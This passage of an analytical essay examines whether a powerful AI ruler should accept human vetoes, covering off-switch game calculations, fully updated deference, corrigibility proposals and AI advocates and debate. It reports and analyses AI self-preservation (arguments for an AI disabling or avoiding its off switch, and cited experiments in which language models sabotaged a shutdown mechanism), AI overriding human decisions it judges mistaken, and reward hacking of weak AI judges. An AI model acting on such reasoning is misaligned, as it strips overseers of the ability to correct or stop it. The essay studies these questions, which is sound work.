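Now suppose people make mistakes. A move is worth +10 if it is good and −50 if it is bad, and the ruler thinks it has a 10% chance of being bad. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If people decide, and wrongly stop a share e of good moves and allow the same share of bad ones, the result is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 50 × e = 9 − 14e. Deferring is better if people err less than about 36% of the time.

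| Chance that the move is bad | Value of acting at once | Value if people decide | Deferring is better if people err less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 − 14e | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 − 10.4e | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 − 10.04e | 0.5% |

The surer the ruler is of its plan, the less human error it can tolerate. The valley's ruler is 99% sure, so with these payoffs it should let people overrule it only if they are right more than 95% of the time.

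People may be better at recognising bad plans than good ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that allows for this. It implies that when acting at once is better than doing nothing, deferring is better still if:

likelihood ratio of a veto > odds that the move is good × (gain if good ÷ loss if bad)

The right-hand side is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 if the chance of a bad move is 10%, and 99 × 0.2 = 19.8 if it is 1%. The less confident ruler should therefore give a veto to a randomly chosen resident who is ten times as likely to object to a bad move as to a good one, but the more confident ruler should not.

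Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and she can't tell good driving from bad. A superintelligent ruler might think everyone in the valley is like the toddler. That would be reasonable on questions of geology, but much less so on whether an old man can manage without his neighbour.

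In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), both the human and the AI may lack relevant facts. A rational AI always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less informed one. In the valley, the ruler might know about the hillside while a resident knows about the spring, so neither would be better informed overall. The paper also finds that giving people extra information can make the AI less willing to defer, so telling residents more wouldn't necessarily help.

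Designers could make the ruler less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants becomes less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and a ruler would have many.

### Listening without obeying

In the game, the ruler has a reason to find out what people would decide, but not necessarily a reason to be bound by their decision. Suppose people err 20% of the time and the chance of a bad move is 10%. Letting them decide then has an expected payoff of 6.2. A ruler that asked them and then decided for itself would do equally well, because after a veto it would expect the move to do more harm than good and would stop voluntarily.

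If the chance of a bad move is only 1%, the move is still worth about 7.7 on average after a veto. A ruler that only asked people's opinion would go ahead, and would expect a better result than if it let them decide. So as long as people answer honestly and the ruler trusts its own judgement, it has no reason to do more than ask them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had other ways to learn, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

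### Obedience when the ruler misunderstands people

A robot that always obeys is limited by the quality of its orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that uses people's orders to work out what they want, then acts on its best estimate. If people sometimes give bad orders and the robot understands those people correctly, the second robot does better on average. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when it would have done the same thing anyway. It eventually gains most from disobeying the people who give the worst orders, though it also learns more slowly from them.

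This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something people care about. In simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore think designers should err on the side of a model that includes too much.

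Suppose the ruler's model of a good home covers safety, size and distance from the shops, and the elderly man's new house is better on all three. The model leaves out neighbours. When he refuses to move, the ruler can conclude only that he prefers a house that is less safe, smaller or farther from the shops, or that he has made a mistake. If it concludes that he made a mistake, it will also raise its estimate of how often people err and become less willing to defer to anyone.

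Milli and colleagues suggest a way to catch this problem. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks each one separately to see whether its model can explain it. With their preferred method of estimating what people want, a correct model should nearly always pass. If the model often fails, the robot should assume the model is missing something and keep obeying. The valley's ruler could try this on small decisions, such as where to put a bus stop, before deciding whether to trust its model on the move.

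More recent work confirms that whether a robot defers depends heavily on its uncertainty about what the person wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot learns from a person's stated preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot has no doubt about what she wants, deferring is never its best choice, even if its certainty is unjustified. If communication carries a penalty, a robot without doubt won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's wishes never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

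*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same researchers, adds that people can look irrational when they must choose between things they can't compare. A resident who has to rank safety against the company of her neighbours might put safety first on Monday and her neighbours first on Thursday. The ruler could mistake this for carelessness. It would learn more if she could say she can't rank the two.

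### Fully updated deference

Even a ruler that starts out uncertain may not stay that way. Arbital's online reference entry *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out an argument, defended by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI which expects to learn what people want has a reason to stop them from switching it off in the meantime.

Suppose the ruler thinks residents care most about safety, about staying together or about keeping their farmland, but doesn't know which. It starts planning for safety, and people rush to switch it off. It infers that safety was the wrong guess. With invented scores out of 100 for how well each option would serve what residents want, its choices are:

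| What the ruler does next | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Compromises between staying together and keeping the farmland | 50 |
| Lets people switch it off and pursue what they want themselves | 60 |
| Avoids the switch, finds out which they want and pursues that | 95 |

If the ruler could choose only between the first two rows, it would let people switch it off because they know what they are aiming for, even though they are less capable. In the last row, people lose that advantage. Because the ruler can foresee that it will learn more, it has a reason to protect itself now, while it is still uncertain.

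Designers can't easily fix this by making the ruler believe that it has nothing more to learn from watching people. The ruler was willing to defer because it thought people would pursue the right thing once it was switched off. But if what people do depends on what they want, watching them will help the ruler learn what they want.

A ruler that had correctly learned what people want would do no harm by resisting them, and they might later be glad that it had. But if it learned in a flawed way, it could gather all the available evidence, reach the wrong conclusion and refuse to let anyone correct it. Scott Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure only of the colour, so it asks people which they prefer and then makes red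 paperclips.

One reply is that the AI's starting assumptions are at fault. If it had given some probability to what people really want, enough evidence should lead it to that answer. It would then resist the off switch only when switching it off really would be worse for people. Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, makes a similar point in an exchange that Alexander published. He argues that the paperclip AI could be so certain of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out everything else from the start. He adds that an AI with slightly wrong aims that still delivered 99.9% of the possible benefit would probably serve people far better than their own unaided efforts.

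Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from what they value, and that the AI wouldn't let them repair the rule. Alexander thinks the central question in the dispute is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

Russell's side seems right that the underlying problem is a bad starting point. But people want an off switch largely because they fear that designers will make mistakes, and the ruler's uncertainty protects them only if the designers got its way of learning right. Uncertainty could still help for a while, because a ruler with a lot left to learn has reason to defer, and people could use that time to inspect what it has concluded so far. After decades of governing the valley, it might have much less left to learn, and so less reason to defer.

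### Building the veto in

Designers might instead commit the ruler directly to accepting vetoes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an AI that already tries to serve people, and building one is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to alter any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept changes to that goal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that training an AI by rewarding deference and penalising avoidance of shutdown could give it a stable willingness to accept correction.

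Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the AI's other aims, so that no benefit could justify evading it. But telling an AI to allow shutdown doesn't reliably work. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown came in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank other instructions, than when it came from the user. These models are about a year old, and none was in a governing role.

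Absolute priority would also make the ruler obey a disastrous order. If the ruler were halfway through evacuating a collapsing hillside and residents panicked and told it to shut down, it would have to stop, however many people were still in their houses.

### Freedom from a benevolent ruler

So far the case for a veto has depended on whether it leads to better decisions. If people err 20% of the time and the chance of a bad move is 1%, letting them decide loses about 1.6 units on average. But they might be entitled to a veto anyway, just as a patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't depend on how often she is wrong about medicine.

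In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of uncontrolled power to defend something like this entitlement. Sparrow compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to a kind owner's pets, which may go anywhere in the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

In Sparrow's account, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify what it does in terms citizens accept, and citizens must be able to check its power if they aren't convinced. A ruler that listened patiently to everyone in the valley would meet at most the first requirement.

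A guarantee that the ruler will never want to harm anyone wouldn't satisfy Sparrow either, because the ruler could still harm people if it wanted to. People would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design meant it could never want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also notes that if the ruler's motives could never change, people would be stuck with any mistake in them, such as a wrong idea of what was good for people.

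This standard of freedom may be too demanding. Any large group of residents could overpower one of their neighbours if they all decided to, so if being able to interfere is enough to make someone a master, nobody has ever been free. Sparrow could answer that the neighbour can look for allies or go to court, and that her opponents would have to organise, whereas the ruler could act alone and nobody could resist it. This difference is big, but it suggests that domination comes in degrees and that people could sensibly accept some of it in return for enough safety. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and these might include living on a hillside that is about to collapse.

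This entitlement wouldn't let one resident block the whole plan, since her authority over her own life doesn't extend to her neighbours' lives. Only the town as a whole could veto the plan, so a majority could still overrule residents who badly wanted to go.

### A veto the ruler can withdraw

A veto that the ruler can withdraw whenever it likes gives the town no leverage by itself, because the ruler would honour the veto only if it changed the ruler's mind. In the earlier example, a ruler that saw a 10% chance of a bad move would stop after a veto even if it were free to withdraw it. A ruler that saw a 1% chance would still expect to gain about 7.7 units by going ahead, so the veto would stop it only if it would lose more than that by withdrawing the veto.

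People who hold a veto can sometimes punish a ruler for withdrawing it. In June 1215 King John of England agreed to Magna Carta, which let a council of 25 barons seize his castles if he broke its terms. Pope Innocent III annulled it at John's request about ten weeks later, and the barons went to war. John died the next year, and his young son's regents reissued the charter to win support, but without the clause about the 25 barons. The barons could do this because they had armies and the crown needed their loyalty. The residents would have neither advantage over a ruler that didn't depend on them.

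The ruler's own values could also give it a reason to let people overrule it, if it cared about keeping its promises or about people's consent. It might then honour a veto that it thought was mistaken, but in Sparrow's view residents would still be unfree, because their influence would depend on its goodwill.

A revocable veto would be more useful if the ruler could withdraw it only after, say, a year's public notice. Residents could still block plans during that year and would have time to use any other leverage they had. But something would have to stop the ruler from shortening the notice period.

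The ruler might even want to give people a veto it couldn't take back. Someone who expects to drink at a party may give a friend her car keys beforehand because she knows she may later feel fit to drive when she isn't. A ruler could worry that an attacker would alter its aims, or that a later version of itself would go wrong without noticing. It would then have a reason to make people's decisions binding rather than advisory, since a corrupted ruler couldn't be trusted to weigh advice. But this would protect people only if the ruler's values were still good when it gave them the veto. If its values were already wrong, it would want to preserve them and might see the veto as a threat.

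## Can personal AI advocates strengthen human objections?

Residents with a veto still have to decide when to use it, and the ruler will know far more about its plan than they do. They might decide better with the help of a personal AI advocate, an AI system that acts for one person and puts her case to a more powerful party, much as a lawyer does.

An advocate could help someone put an objection into words. The elderly man might start by saying only that he would rather stay, and after a few questions explain what his neighbour does for him. If the advocate kept his confidences, it could tell the ruler that the plan separates people who look after each other, without revealing that he struggles to live alone. It could also search the ruler's records on the spring for evidence, and argue with the ruler faster than any resident could. It could find forty other people who worry about the spring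 and combine what they have seen. It could also bargain over terms, such as keeping neighbours next door to each other.

Most of this would make objections more informative. Combining and bargaining can also add leverage, but mainly by helping people use the leverage they already have. In the orchard game, an advocate would make it easier for the woman to protest, but that wouldn't help her against a government that loses nothing by ignoring her.

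### Agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the best-known case for personal AI advocates in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They worry about technology companies rather than a superintelligent ruler. They expect the first successful AI agents to be "platform agents", which would shop, search and send messages for people while serving the companies that control the agents. They propose building "agent advocates" instead, which would represent only their users.

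Kapoor and colleagues think this will happen only if people have capable AI models that no platform owns and affordable computing power to run them. They think advocates also need open technical standards, so that they can deal with any service, and credentials that show who is responsible for them. The last condition is that regulators stop the big platforms from shutting advocates out.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that websites already block AI agents, often secretly, under rules that companies wrote for bots that copy pages in bulk. In a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be free to send an agent,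 and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. They hope that agents could then find grievances that many users share and coordinate complaints or departures.

These proposals depend on a government that can overrule the companies, but in the valley the ruler would be the government. If advocates needed its permission to inspect records or contact one another, it could withdraw that permission as soon as they became inconvenient. The residents would have to secure their advocates' access, and any other limits on the ruler's power, before it took over.

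### Habermolt

Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents can speak for people. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's agent interviews her and writes what it learns into a memory. The agent joins discussions on a schedule she sets, choosing those in which it judges that it knows her well enough to represent her. It writes an opinion on her behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposed statements. The website combines the agents' rankings to choose the winning statement. The user can at any time correct what her agent wrote, and the website then recalculates the result.

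By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how much the agents' opinions resembled one another, how good the winning statements were and how often users corrected their agents. They did not directly measure whether the opinions matched what users thought.

One weak point is the interview, because the agent's questions can sway the person's view. In the essay *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a parent discussing whether to ban social media for children under 15. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The study did not measure how large this effect is.

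Opinions that agents wrote from memory, without an interview on the topic, were more alike. Their average similarity was 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Neither longer memories nor running the agents elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, made opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may already have more distinctive views. But it suggests that an agent with little information falls back on what language models tend to say.

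If three residents object only because the same model asked them leading questions about floods, the ruler learns much less than it would from three independent objections, so it should give them less weight.

Agreement also favours bland statements. Low and colleagues compared the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using two AI judges and ten discussions. The site's winners were the most representative. When the alternative was a statement that a single model had written from the same opinions, one judge preferred the site's winner in 62% of clear cases and the other in 93%. But the winners scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, though the judges disagreed sharply about whether those statements still represented people.

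In the valley, "the new site should meet everyone's needs" could easily beat "the spring runs dry in August", especially if only the shepherds know about the spring. A ruler looking for its own mistakes should therefore read the separate objections, not just the winning statement.

The third weak point is that few people return to check their agents' opinions. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site revised one, even though the site sent weekly emails pointing out something the agent might have got wrong. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Low and Duys think people don't bother when nothing depends on the outcome, so residents facing a move might be more careful. But they would still have a lot to check, because correcting an agent's memory changes only what it writes in future. Users have to find and fix its earlier opinions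 one by one.

### When the other side has a better AI

Jan Kulveit, who also worked on the idea of gradual disempowerment, doubts that advocates would protect people's influence. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), he points out that states and companies will have AI systems too, and can pay for much more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but she can sometimes outsmart them because they are human. She would have less hope if her side used a cheap model and the company used the best one available.

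Even if every AI were equally capable, the company's systems would share information and work towards the same goal, while the advocates would serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. He accepts that advocates would probably help slightly, and prefers a world with them to one where only companies and states have AI representatives.

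An experiment with real belongings supports part of his argument. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told an AI what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without consulting them again. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

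For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

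The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading small items, so people with more at stake might examine their deals more closely.

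Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated bargaining over electronics, vehicles and houses. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three less capable models as the weak ones. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak sellers received about 9.5% less on average and weak buyers paid up to 2.1% more. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weak models, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets when asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and paid more than the list price. An advocate that told the ruler the least its client would accept could harm that client in the same way.

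These losses are fairly small, but they probably understate the problem in the valley. The gap between two commercial models may be tiny compared with the gap between an advocate and a superintelligence. The buyers and sellers could also walk away from a bad deal, which limited their losses. A resident who can't refuse to move lacks that protection, however good her advocate is.

People might be tempted to let their advocates act alone. In an experiment with 243 participants, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people preferred an AI that only advised them but earned most when they had access to one that bargained for them. People with advisers often changed or ignored the advice, partly because they were thinking about their relationships with the other players, which they may have valued as well as the money. A resident who lets her advocate act alone may get a better price for her orchard,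 but she will have fewer chances to notice that it has misunderstood her.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Advocates could also argue against the ruler before a third party, such as a court or a meeting of residents. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it, so the judge could reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

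The latest results are encouraging for human judges but mixed for AI ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Some judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Others heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

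| Who judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting, after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Individual people started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so just making them doubt their first answers could account for about half of their gain. The result for voting is more promising, and suggests that a town meeting should let people vote separately after a debate, since discussing the question together afterwards brought no further improvement. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the fall for Gemma, a much smaller model, probably isn't.

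In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an advocate should give people something they can check, such as a date to visit the spring. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange.

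Judges may also become less reliable as debaters learn what persuades them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions in front of the judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. This worked only because they limited each criticism to 150 words. In early tests without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more, whether or not the solution was correct. A meeting in the valley might need a similar limit for both sides.

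The same model argued both sides in all three studies, so the studies don't show that a weak advocate arguing for the truth would beat a far more capable ruler. The residents could ask for a copy of the ruler as their advocate, which would make the two sides equally skilled, but they would then have to trust the copy.

### Whose advocate is it?

A ruler that supplied the town's advocates could use them against the people they represent. It might reward them for keeping clients calm, which would teach them to talk people out of objecting. It could also learn everything residents told their advocates in confidence. If the elderly man admitted that he struggles to live alone, the ruler could use that to put him in the care home he was trying to avoid.

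An outside company might be safer, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that a company may serve its users at first and later stop doing so. They favour open models, which people could run on their own computers or on private rented ones. A resident could then stop anyone from quietly changing her advocate. But a model that runs on her own computer will probably be much weaker than the ruler, so she may have to choose between an advocate she controls and one that can keep up with the ruler. Even full control wouldn't guarantee loyalty. Kapoor and colleagues admit that making an agent loyal is "far from solved."

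An honest advocate can also share the ruler's blind spots. A copy of the ruler would have learned from the same records, so it wouldn't know about the crack in the rock either. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that using different models helps. When seven AI judges built on a mix of models discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven were copies of one model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be chance. Different models may still have learned similar things, as the similar opinions on Habermolt suggest. An advocate would be more independent of the ruler if it asked the shepherds what they have seen.

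A resident would find it hard to tell whether her advocate still spoke for her. People in Project Deal who had weaker agents didn't notice, and a disloyal agent could be charming and say it had done its best. Clients often can't judge their lawyers' work either, but they can rely partly on professional bodies that punish lawyers who betray them. Kapoor and colleagues suggest credentials certifying that an agent has a duty to its user. In the valley, whoever issued these credentials would have to be independent of the ruler and able to test the advocates.

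A resident could check her advocate by writing down her objection before speaking to it, then comparing her version with what the advocate sent. If an advocate distorted one message in ten, checking 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one. If it distorted only one in a thousand, the chance would be about 2%, and the distorted message might be the one about the move. She should therefore check every message about decisions that can't be undone. She should also be able to object without an advocate, because a disloyal one could otherwise silence her completely.
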